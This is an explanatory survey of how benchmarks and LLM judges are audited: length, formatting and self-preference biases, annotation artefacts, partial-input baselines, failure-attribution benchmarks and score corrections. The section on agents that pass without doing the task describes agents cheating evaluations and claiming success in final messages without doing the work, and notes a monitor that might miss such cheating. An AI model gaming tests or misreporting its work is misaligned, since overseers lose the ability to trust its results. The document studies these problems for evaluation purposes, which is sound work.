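Length bias is a tendency to favour longer or shorter answers when quality is equal. It affected AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that developers could easily exploit this bias. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

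Their correction uses a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer:

P(win) = logistic(m + φ × tanh(d) + c × g), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

- m is the judge's general preference for the model over the baseline.
- d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less.
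- φ is how strongly length affects the model's chance of winning.
- g is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and c is how much the model's chances depend on it.

After fitting the regression, the benchmark sets d to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, if m is −0.4, the length term is +0.6 and the instruction term is zero, the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.2), or 55%. Setting d to zero removes the length term and lowers the prediction to logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

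With the correction, the baseline model's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for that improvement is fairly weak (p = 0.07).

A developer could also cheat by cutting answers short wherever the model did badly, because the regression would then attribute the losses to length. To prevent this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

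A longer answer can also be better because it covers more. The regression estimates φ from ordinary answers, so if a model's answers are longer when they contain more useful content, the correction may remove wins the model deserved. Agreement with Chatbot Arena cannot show whether this happens, because length influences human voters too.

### Testing length at equal quality

Later studies have tried to separate length from quality. Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

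| Judge | Bias towards padded answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. They therefore favoured longer answers when the extra text was useful, but three of them also rewarded padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, which may have biased the two Gemini judges towards it.

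Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, and suggest that length bias now deserves less attention. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation was only 0.0025, though it strongly preferred padded answers in Soumik's test. Differences in quality between the MT-Bench answers could hide a preference for padding.

An analyst who already has human verdicts can test a judge for length bias without collecting new answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is right. A judge that scores 85% on the first group and 65% on the second has a length bias of +20 points. *AudioJudge* (2025) uses pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties. Every judge preferred the longer answers, but the ranking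 of models barely changed because the bias did not favour any particular model.

Formatting can bias a judge more than length does. Soumik compared five judges on a sample of 30 pairs of answers, each pair giving the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and in plain prose. Four of the judges preferred the markdown version in 73% to 97% of pairs, while two people who reviewed the same pairs preferred it only 57% of the time. AlpacaEval's length correction does not remove this bias.

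### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own answers above equally good answers from other models. A judge that often picks its own answers is not necessarily biased, because those answers may be better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two other models score answers from 20 judges, and kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, at 0.741 − 0.434 = +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest result, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, which indicates a bias against its own answers. The method cannot distinguish a judge recognising its own work from a judge preferring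 a style that it also uses.

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer simply because it finds the question hard. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 33.5% chance of being the better answer, and other models' wrong answers about 41%. About half of the earlier self-preference results they reproduced were no longer significant after this control.

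Objective criteria do not remove the bias entirely. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judge models whether solutions to LiveCodeBench problems would pass each test, then compared the verdicts with the real results. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to miss the failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. A model that misunderstood a problem while writing the code may well misunderstand it again while grading, so it could show this bias without recognising its own work.

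Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was worst in pairwise comparisons. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against rubrics, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A panel of judges from different developers reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Hiding the author's name from the judge is a sensible precaution. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges were not told who had produced an answer. Labelling an answer as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. But hiding the name may not be enough, because research described in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) suggests that judges favour text that is more predictable to them.

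### Constant offsets and inconsistent marks

A judge that marks too generously can still be useful. Suppose experts give three answers marks of 2, 3 and 4. One judge gives the same answers 3, 4 and 5, so subtracting one point from each reproduces the experts' marks. Another judge gives them 4, 2 and 3. Its average matches the experts', so it has no overall bias, but it ranks the worst answer first.

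Calibration converts a judge's marks to the experts' scale, using a sample that both have marked. It can remove a constant offset, because the same adjustment works for every answer, but not inconsistency, because two answers that the judge marked alike get the same corrected mark even if experts would mark them differently.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four model judges' ratings of replies to 1,000 mental health conversations with ratings of the same replies by three experts with psychiatric training. The experts rated seven attributes on a five-point scale without knowing who had written each reply. The judges' average bias ranged from −0.144 for o4-mini on informativeness to +0.816 for GPT-4o on empathy.

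The table compares empathy with safety, which covers avoiding harmful suggestions. Consistency is an intraclass correlation. A value of 1 means the judge and the experts agree perfectly on the differences between models, even if one gives higher scores overall.

| Judge | Empathy bias | Empathy consistency | Safety bias | Safety consistency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.64 | 0.91 | +0.12 | 0.69 (0.33 to 0.96) |
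| GPT-4o | +0.82 | 0.84 | +0.22 | 0.48 (0.12 to 0.86) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.70 | 0.84 | +0.21 | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.87) |
| o4-mini | +0.58 | 0.88 | +0.25 | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.70) |

Bias alone doesn't show where the judges are reliable. It is smaller for safety than for empathy, but much of the empathy error is an offset that calibration could reduce, while the judges and the experts disagree about which models are safer. Badawi and colleagues conclude that safety still needs human review. Even the empathy figures are uncertain, with intervals about 0.5 wide.

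The low safety figures may partly reflect how similar the models were in safety. The experts' average safety marks for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance, so small disagreements could easily change the order. Because the analysis used each model's average over all the conversations, it does not show how often a judge would miss a single dangerous reply.

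The scale stops at 5, so GPT-4o cannot overrate a reply that the experts gave 5. Subtracting the 0.82 offset from every GPT-4o score would therefore underrate the best replies. An analyst should measure the offset at several score levels instead.

### Error analysis of the judges in RUMBA

Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues (2026), in *RUMBA*, sorted judges' errors in the same way that other researchers sort models' errors. RUMBA has 1,543 questions that test whether a model remembers details from long Russian conversations, and an English translation of the whole set. POLLUX, a judge trained for Russian, graded the Russian answers, and DeepSeek-R1 graded the English ones. Both compared each answer with a reference and chose one of four labels:

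- 0 for a wrong or missing answer
- 1 for an incomplete answer
- 2 for a correct answer
- 3 for a correct answer with unsupported extra details

The benchmark counts 0 and 1 as failures, and 2 and 3 as passes.

A linguist examined cases in which the judge disagreed with the human label, 77 for POLLUX (5.0% of the questions) and 96 for DeepSeek-R1 (6.2%).

| Human label | Judge's label | Effect | POLLUX | DeepSeek-R1 |
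|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong or incomplete | False rejection | 21 | 10 |
| Correct with extras | Wrong or incomplete | False rejection | 16 | 1 |
| Wrong | Correct, with or without extras | False acceptance | 21 | 32 |
| Incomplete | Correct, with or without extras | False acceptance | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong | Incomplete | None, both fail | 9 | 30 |
| Correct, with or without extras | The other of these two labels | None, both pass | 10 | 19 |

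POLLUX made 37 false rejections and 21 false acceptances, while DeepSeek-R1 made 11 false rejections and 36 false acceptances. Both erred most often by misjudging whether the answer had the same essential meaning as the reference. In 21 cases, POLLUX gave mostly plausible reasoning and then a verdict that contradicted it. An analyst who read only the labels would miss this contradiction.

If these were all the errors in one set of 1,543 answers, POLLUX would lower the Russian score by 16 answers, or 1.0 percentage point, and DeepSeek-R1 would raise the English score by 25 answers, or 1.6 points. Together, these errors would make a model look 2.7 points better in English than in Russian. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.6% in Russian and 82.0% in English, so grading could account for most of that gap. Shevtsova and colleagues warn that the two judges may be calibrated differently. The judges also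 graded different text, so the counts do not show how they would compare on the same answers.

### Similar error rates, different rankings

Two judges can make the same number of errors and still disagree about which model is better. Suppose one model answers questions tersely and another adds many extra details. A strict judge sometimes rejects the second model's correct answers because of the extra details, while a lenient judge sometimes accepts its wrong answers because of them.

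| | Terse model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 720 |
| Correct answers the strict judge rejects | 5 | 50 |
| Passes from the strict judge | 695 | 670 |
| Wrong answers the lenient judge accepts | 5 | 50 |
| Passes from the lenient judge | 705 | 770 |

Each judge makes 55 errors in 2,000 verdicts, an error rate of 2.75%. The wordy model is actually ahead by 20 answers, but the strict judge puts the terse model ahead by 25, and the lenient judge puts the wordy model ahead by 65.

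### How to validate a judge

A high agreement figure is not enough to validate a judge, partly because it may leave out difficult cases. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but correcting for chance would give a kappa of about 0.70 if people and the judge chose each answer equally often. The agreement figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa probably includes them.

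Results from another benchmark are also a poor guide. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar kappas on MT-Bench, 0.49 and 0.47. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, they had 0.88 and 0.28. An analyst therefore needs to test the judge on the benchmark where it will be used:

1. Fix the judge's version, prompt and settings, and remove model names from the answers. For pairwise comparisons, run both orders.
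2. Draw a random sample of answers from every model and every score level, and weight the results to match the full benchmark.
3. Have at least two qualified people mark the sample blind, and measure their agreement before they settle their differences.
4. Make a separate table for each model with its false rejections and false acceptances, or its average offset at each score level. If a judge rejects 10 of 100 correct answers from one model, the 95% margin on that 10% rate is about six percentage points either way, so small differences between models need larger samples.
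5. Read the errors and sort them by cause. Test any suspected bias by changing one thing, such as the order of the answers, the amount of padding or the author label.
6. If the offset is steady, calibrate the judge on part of the human-marked sample and test it on the rest. If the marks are inconsistent, change the prompt or the judge, or have people do the grading.
7. Repeat the test after any change to the judge or its prompt, using some newly marked answers if the old ones helped to choose the new prompt. Repeat it from time to time even without a planned change, because providers sometimes update hosted models without notice.

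## Testing for annotation artefacts and shortcuts

The audits described so far looked for wrong marks. A model can also score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A pattern in the items may give the answer away, or the scorer may pass an agent that never did the task. To find patterns that give answers away, analysts hide part of each item and check whether a predictor can still get the answer.

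### How crowd workers gave the answers away

This kind of testing became common in research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). A pair is labelled entailment if the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it might be true. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. They saw a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. One caption was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The hypotheses were that at least three people were on the dock (entailment), that the woman was selling sticks to support her family (neutral), and that she was not taking money for them (contradiction).

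In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, neutral sentences by adding a purpose, and entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Even the word "cat" suggested a contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

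To measure how much these habits revealed about the labels, the researchers trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. This is a partial-input baseline, a predictor given only part of each item. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

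The best of three full models scored 86.5% on SNLI, with 93.4% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Deleting the easy items would not necessarily fix the dataset. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would make the word a clue to the other two labels.

Items written by language models contain similar patterns. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on data from three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that some of these patterns are common across the models.

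### HANS and word-overlap rules

A classifier given only the hypothesis cannot detect shortcuts that involve both the premise and the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were predicting entailment by matching words, and built a test set, HANS, around three rules of this kind.

| Rule | Example where the rule fails |
|---|---|
| A premise implies any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
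| A premise implies any unbroken sequence of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| A premise implies any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

HANS has 30,000 items, and shortcut rules give the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half. Four models trained on MultiNLI scored nearly 100% on the first half but mostly below 10% on the second, where guessing would score 50%. One of them, BERT, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set but 0% on HANS items that swapped the subject and object.

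Crowd workers averaged 76% on the items, with almost the same accuracy on both halves, and three linguists averaged 97%, so the items were not simply too hard. MultiNLI's training data did little to steer models away from the rules, since 2,158 examples supported the first rule and only 261 contradicted it.

### What a partial-input result can prove

If a partial-input baseline fails, the dataset may still contain artefacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The two words together determined the label:

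| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains all three labels, so one code word alone doesn't help a model predict the label. A model given both code words can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

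SNLI contains a weaker version of this problem. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%, and giving it just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of the items it had missed (4.5 / 29.9). In one item, where the hypothesis was that a boy was crying, adding the noun "camera" changed the classifier's answer from entailment to contradiction, probably because people in the training captions tend to smile at cameras.

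A successful baseline proves that a clue exists, but a model that sees the whole item may not rely on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with 600 items from SNLI and a related task, chosen because a simple model had solved them. They kept the target sentence and edited the context so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts a premise set in a green field but follows from the edited premise, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara.

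A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and fail every edited item. The full model scored at least 75% on seven of the eight types of edit, but only 42% when neutral became entailment. It was therefore using the premise, but this is only a minimum requirement for reasoning, because a model that looks for matching words, as those tested on HANS appeared to do, also uses the premise.

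### Four tests for benchmarks of failure attribution

Failure attribution means identifying the step or agent that caused a run to fail. Analysts who use a model judge to sort failures depend on its ability to do this, which several benchmarks measure. A high score should mean that the judge compared the faulty step with the rest of the log. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines three of these benchmarks and proposes four tests of whether their scores meet this standard.

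**Input restriction** asks whether part of the log is enough to predict the labelled step. Most of the predictors in the study give each step a separate score and choose the highest:

Ŷ = the step t with the highest s(xₜ, t, T)

Here xₜ is the text of step t, and T is the number of steps. The scoring function s scores each step separately, so it cannot detect contradictions between steps. If it still finds the error, the benchmark does not require comparing steps.

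**Cue following** asks whether a judge relies on a particular clue. Let f(X) be the judge's answer for log X, and c(X) the step that the clue points to. The analyst makes an edit τ that moves the clue but leaves the error in place, then calculates

F = Pr[ f(τ(X)) = c(τ(X)), given that f(X) = c(X) and c(τ(X)) ≠ c(X) ]

F is the share of answers that move with the clue, counting only logs where the judge originally chose the clue's step. The analyst also measures the change in accuracy, because moving a clue can cause a judge to make mistakes even when its answer doesn't follow the clue.

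**Residual accuracy** is the judge's accuracy on the logs that the restricted predictor gets wrong. Let G be the share of all logs that only the judge gets right, and L the share that only the predictor gets right. The logs that both get right cancel out, so

judge's accuracy − predictor's accuracy = G − L

A difference near zero may mean that the two agree on nearly everything, or that each succeeds on many logs where the other fails.

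An **aggregation** check tests whether a ranking depends on the mix of items or the metric. If one method leads by d₁ points on one type of failure and trails by d₂ on another, its overall lead is w × d₁ − (1 − w) × d₂, where w is the first type's share of the items. The methods tie when w = d₂/(d₁ + d₂). If w is close to that value in the benchmark, a slightly different selection of items could reverse the ranking.

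### ALFAgent and the missing reasoning

Judges in the Who&When Pro benchmark must find the one error inserted into each agent run. The error was introduced by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. Some of the logs come from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household tasks. In these logs, the steps after the error contain no written reasoning, so choosing the last step with reasoning finds the error in 310 of 311 logs (99.7%), without considering what the reasoning contains.

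The errors can also be detected from wording. A word-based classifier that reads one step at a time found all 311 ALFAgent errors, while GPT-4.1 found only 58.8% of them. On smolagents, the only other system in the benchmark that records reasoning, the classifier found 95.2% of the errors.

To test whether judges rely on the point where the reasoning stops, Xu and Gao had another model write plausible reasoning for every empty step after the error. They also fine-tuned two small models on ALFAgent's labels, twice each, and tested them only on tasks outside their training data.

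| Judge | Accuracy on original logs | Accuracy with later reasoning added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% and 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |

On the original logs, the fine-tuned judges beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points. The added reasoning lowered their scores by 31 to 99 points, but lowered those of the judges without fine-tuning by at most 9. A control supports the explanation that the fine-tuned judges had learned to look for where the reasoning stops. In one run of the 1.5B model, adding a generic sentence to the steps after the error lowered the score by 59 points, while adding it to the steps before the error did not lower it.

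The follow rate F would not have measured most of this dependence, because at most 8.4% of a fine-tuned judge's answers moved to the new last step with reasoning. The other wrong answers were at other steps after the error.

The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B still beat GPT-4.1 after the edit. This does not show that it had learned to compare steps, because the wording clue remained and the one-step classifier still found 91% of the errors. The wording may carry traces of how the errors were inserted, or it may simply state the mistake. In one log, the agent decides that a CD is close enough to a cellphone to complete the task, an error that a careful reader could recognise from that step alone. In another, it assumes that it has found a book, and only an earlier step shows that it has not. Xu and Gao could not distinguish between the two explanations.

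### AFTraj and the mix of failures

AFTraj's official test has 163 failures, of which 108 are inserted errors and 55 are natural mistakes. A classifier that reads only the current step found 82 of these failures. GPT-4.1 also found 82, but only 36 were the same, so each found 46 that the other missed. GPT-4.1's residual accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the 81 failures the classifier missed, was therefore 57%.

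| Method | Inserted errors found (of 108) | Natural errors found (of 55) | Total found (of 163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step word classifier | 71 | 11 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 30 | 82 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B's internal activations | 84 | 17 | 101 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69 | 30 | 99 |

The probe, a simple classifier that takes another model's internal state as input, ranks first overall because it does well on inserted errors. It leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 15 of the 108 inserted errors (13.9 percentage points) but trails by 13 of the 55 natural ones (23.6 points). The two would tie if inserted errors made up 23.6 / (13.9 + 23.6), or 63%, of the test, and they actually make up 66%. A developer who wants to debug real failures would probably prefer DeepSeek V4 Pro.

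Part of the difference could come from the subject matter rather than the type of error, because every coding failure in the test is an inserted error and most natural errors come from agent tasks.

### Aegis and blaming every agent

In Aegis, a judge must name the agents at fault in a conversation among several agents. The micro-F1 score pools the names from all conversations and combines precision P (the share of accused agents who were at fault) with recall R (the share of agents at fault whom the judge accused) as 2PR/(P + R). A predictor that accuses everyone scores 49.2% (P = 37.8%, R = 70.2%). GPT-4.1 scores 50.0% (P = 56.0%, R = 45.1%), and the difference is within sampling error.

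Exact-set accuracy gives credit only for naming exactly the right agents. This matters because accusing every agent would be useless to someone who has to investigate each one. On this metric, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the predictor 1.5%.

The audit also found an ordinary scoring error. The labels contained 417 names that matched no agent in the conversation, and 275 of them differed from an agent's name only in capital letters or spacing. After Xu and Gao fixed these, GPT-4.1's micro-F1 rose to 67.3% and the predictor's to 62.9%.

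### Labels that usually fall on the last step

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report a similar problem in logs from τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Always blaming the last step matched the labelled step 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of failures. Most of these agents had given up without any single step making success impossible, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent stopped. The researchers replayed runs and confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). On failures with a confirmed step, rules that pick a step by its position did little better than chance.

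One recommended measure is positional lift, which is a method's accuracy minus the accuracy of the best rule among "always first", "always middle" and "always last". To avoid favouring the rules, the analyst chooses the best one on half the logs and measures its accuracy on the other half. On airline tasks attempted by Llama 3.1 70B, the method proposed alongside this measure scored 0.31 and the "always last" rule scored 0.67, a lift of −0.36.

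A negative lift can come from a disagreement over definitions. A Mistral judge scored 0.41 on another set of airline failures, but 0.85 once the prompt defined the label as the point where an agent gives up. On one set of logs from the older Who&When benchmark, the best published method scored 0.52 and the best position rule scored 0.16. Some methods therefore find errors that position cannot predict.

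### Multiple-choice questions without the question

An analyst can test a multiple-choice benchmark for shortcuts by showing a model only the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that every model tested this way beat random guessing. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, whose science questions mostly have four options, but that score includes lucky guesses. If GPT-5 identified the correct answer to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest with a 25% chance of being right, then k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.557, so k is about 41%.

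Models scored much higher on ARC and MMLU when given the questions as well as the answer options, so the options alone cannot fully explain those scores. On the graduate-level benchmark SuperGPQA, however, GPT-5 Mini and two other models without reasoning scored almost as well without the question as with it. Their scores with the question may therefore depend heavily on shortcuts.

A large language model's success without the question is harder to interpret than the 2018 hypothesis-only classifier's, because the classifier could use only patterns in its training set. A language model can also use general knowledge, infer the missing question, or reproduce an item memorised in training. Stronger models can therefore score higher on partial inputs even if the benchmark has no more artefacts than before.

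*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate harmless inference from shortcuts. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each see only the options, choose an answer and guess the original question. A model judge compares the guess with the original. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models choose the right answer but guess the wrong question. For example, if the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut, or because it infers that the question is about recycling, which is harmless.

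On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but the tool classified only 6% as shortcuts. The shortcut rate was 12% on MMLU, 23% on SocialIQA and 31% on HellaSwag. In a check of 271 items, the model judge agreed with people 82% of the time (kappa 0.61).

The low shortcut rate for TruthfulQA may be too reassuring. BenchMarker also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. A model that had memorised an item could reconstruct the question from the options, and the shortcut test would count this as harmless inference. The models also guess the question after choosing an answer, so the guess may not show how they chose that answer.

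Removing the shortcut items did not change the ranking of ten models across the 12 benchmarks. Removing items with two or more writing errors, such as unclear wording, moved some models by two places. Shortcuts can thus make a benchmark a poor measure of an ability without affecting the ranking, as long as they help all the models about equally.

Adding answer options can create new faults. MMLU-Pro added options written by language models to make MMLU harder, and average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. But the shortcut rate stayed at 12%, and the share of questions that Balepur and colleagues flagged for having more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question already had "zero" as the correct change in an element's atomic number, and the new options included the equivalent answer "does not change".

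### Image questions without the image

The equivalent test for an image benchmark is to remove the image. Feng and colleagues list several tasks in which earlier researchers found artefacts this way, including answering questions about pictures, holding conversations about pictures and navigating simulated spaces. Removing the text can also reveal artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues cite a study in which models meant to locate the object a phrase describes did well even without the phrase.

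A text-only model might answer correctly without seeing the picture by using general knowledge (e.g. that bananas are usually yellow), inferring the answer from the options, or having memorised the item. Each shortcut needs a different fix. Questions about unusual pictures, such as one of a green banana, would be hard to answer from general knowledge. Better-worded options would remove clues to the answer, and new items would reduce the benefit of memorisation.

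Residual accuracy can show how much a model gains from the images. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right with the images and 450 without them.

| | Right without image | Wrong without image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with image | 420 | 380 | 800 |
| Wrong with image | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The model's residual accuracy is 380 out of 550, or 69%, so it often answers correctly with the image when the text alone was not enough. It also gets 30 questions wrong with the image that it got right without it. With four options, the same calculation as for ARC suggests that only about 267 of the 450 correct answers without the image would not be guesses. Repeating the test with the options in a different order would help to identify the guesses.

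This comparison still does not show whether the model relies on the picture or the text for the 420 questions it gets right both ways. To find out, an analyst can replace the picture with a similar one that changes the correct answer, much as Srikanth and Rudinger edited the premises. A model that relies on the text will tend to keep its old answer.

Who&When Pro also includes logs from agents that analyse videos. A rule that always picks the final step as the error can do well on these without using the video or the log. The rule found 63.3% of the errors, averaged over two systems, while GPT-4.1 found 59.8%. On one of the systems, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that the rule missed, but missed 39 that the rule found.

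### Agents that pass without doing the task

An agent can sometimes get a passing mark in a way the task's author did not intend. This includes deliberate cheating and accidental passes, such as those of the airline agent that did nothing. Such passes also overlap with contamination, as when a coding model remembers the fix for a task in SWE-bench Verified.

Successful cheating counts as a pass, so an analyst who reads only the failures would miss it. Suppose two agents each pass 70 of 100 tasks, and their logs show that one cheated on 1 of its passes and the other on 25. Both score 70%, but the first passed 69 tasks without cheating and the second passed 45.

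Rare cheating is easy to miss in a sample. If an agent cheated in 1% of its passes, an analyst would have to read about 300 randomly chosen passes for a 95% chance of finding a case. A cheating rate applies only to the benchmark where the analyst measured it, because some benchmarks offer more opportunities to cheat than others. The number of honest passes may understate an agent's ability, because the agent may cheat on tasks it could have done honestly.

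The reviewer has to read the log and check that the agent's actions produced the result the task asked for, because an agent can report success in its final message whether or not it did the work. Automatic screening can help choose which runs to read first. Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor that uses a model's internal activations to detect runs that failed without an error message. If it were set to flag 10% of good runs, only a quarter of its alarms would be correct when 5% of runs had failed, and 6% when 1% had. Because the monitor was designed to find incomplete work, it might miss an agent that reached the required result by cheating.

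## Correcting scores and rankings after an audit

After an audit confirms a defect, the benchmark's maintainers can respond in four ways. The choice depends mainly on whether the models were given a sound question and whether their outputs still exist.

| Response | When it is sound | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore saved outputs | The question was sound, but the answer key or scorer was wrong | Some models' outputs may be missing |
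| Repair the item and rerun it | The question, files or environment were faulty, and experts agree on the repair | New runs may use different software or settings |
| Remove the item | Nobody can repair it, or the answer is easy to find without doing the task | The remaining items may cover less of the ability, or favour one model |
| Keep the score and publish a correction | The defects are too numerous to repair, or the outputs are gone | People may go on quoting the old score |

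OpenAI chose the last option for SWE-Bench Pro, publishing its audit without issuing repaired scores.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the other three on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in reproducing scientific results. They read the logs of passes and failures. If an agent had done the work correctly and still failed, they edited the task or its grading. If an agent could copy the answer from an existing file, or the task needed data that no longer existed, they usually removed the task or the affected question. They left ordinary agent mistakes alone. They edited 15 tasks and removed 16. For example, one plot showed the same value rounded in its legend and unrounded in its title, so they changed the scorer to accept both.

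### Removing only one model's failures

Suppose two models each pass 70 of 100 items. Twenty items are defective, and each model passes ten of those more or less by luck. The first model's developer audits only that model's failures and removes the ten defective items among them. The first model now scores 70 out of 90, or 77.8%. The second model had passed five of the removed items, so it scores 65 out of 90, or 72.2%. Removing all 20 defective items would have left both models at 60 out of 80, or 75%.

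Removing tasks by a rule that doesn't depend on the models' results avoids this problem. Epoch AI, for example, runs only the 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

### Recovering the true score from the recorded one

If the analyst knows how often the scorer makes each kind of error, the score can be corrected without changing any items. The formula from the first section, q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, rearranges to q = a + p(1 − a − b). Solving for p gives

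p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the recorded score q is 0.73, the false acceptance rate a is 0.05 and the false rejection rate b is 0.10, the true success rate p is (q − a) / (1 − a − b) = 0.68 / 0.85 = 0.80. Epidemiologists have used this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction becomes unstable as a + b approaches 1, because the recorded score then barely depends on the true one. Suppose the true rate is still 0.80 but a and b are both 0.45, so the recorded score is 0.53. If the analyst estimates b as 0.47, the formula gives 0.08 / 0.08, or 100%. The same two-point overestimate with the better scorer would give 82%.

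### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

In practice, the analyst estimates a and b from a sample of answers that people have also marked. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score:

Var(p) ≈ [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² × b(1 − b)/m₁ ] / (1 − a − b)²

Here n is the number of answers the scorer marked, m₀ is the number of wrong answers in the human-marked sample, and m₁ is the number of correct ones. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from the uncertainty in a and b.

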